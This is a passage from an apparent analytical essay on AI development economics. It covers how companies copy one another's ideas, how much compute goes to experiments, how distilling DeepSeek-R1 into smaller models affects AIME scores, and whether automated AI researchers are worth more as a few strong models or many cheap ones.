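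These companies seem to need more than ideas, because they can already copy those from others. Several developers released reasoning models within months of o1, for example. Yet MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Some of those experiments must test their own inventions, so the figures don't show exactly how much compute copying saves. But they suggest that a developer has a lot of testing to do even when a good idea has been shown to work elsewhere, as Narang's results would lead us to expect. New ideas from automated researchers wouldn't come with that evidence.

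Leading companies and smaller developers also copy each other. The leading companies read academic papers, study open models, and hire people who know how smaller developers work. A small group's discovery can therefore speed up the whole field without helping the group catch up.

Epoch AI thinks that distillation helps smaller companies most, and guesses that it narrows a tenfold gap in compute several-fold but doesn't close it. Distillation could also make automated researchers cheaper to run, though less capable. The table shows how scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, fall as developers distill DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models.

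| Model | Active parameters | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

For research, that loss of ability could outweigh the saving. In Prime Intellect's speedrun tests, weak and strong models had much the same ideas, but the strong ones were better at judging which to keep. When large tests are the main expense, a company may get more from a few capable researchers who choose those tests well than from many cheap ones.
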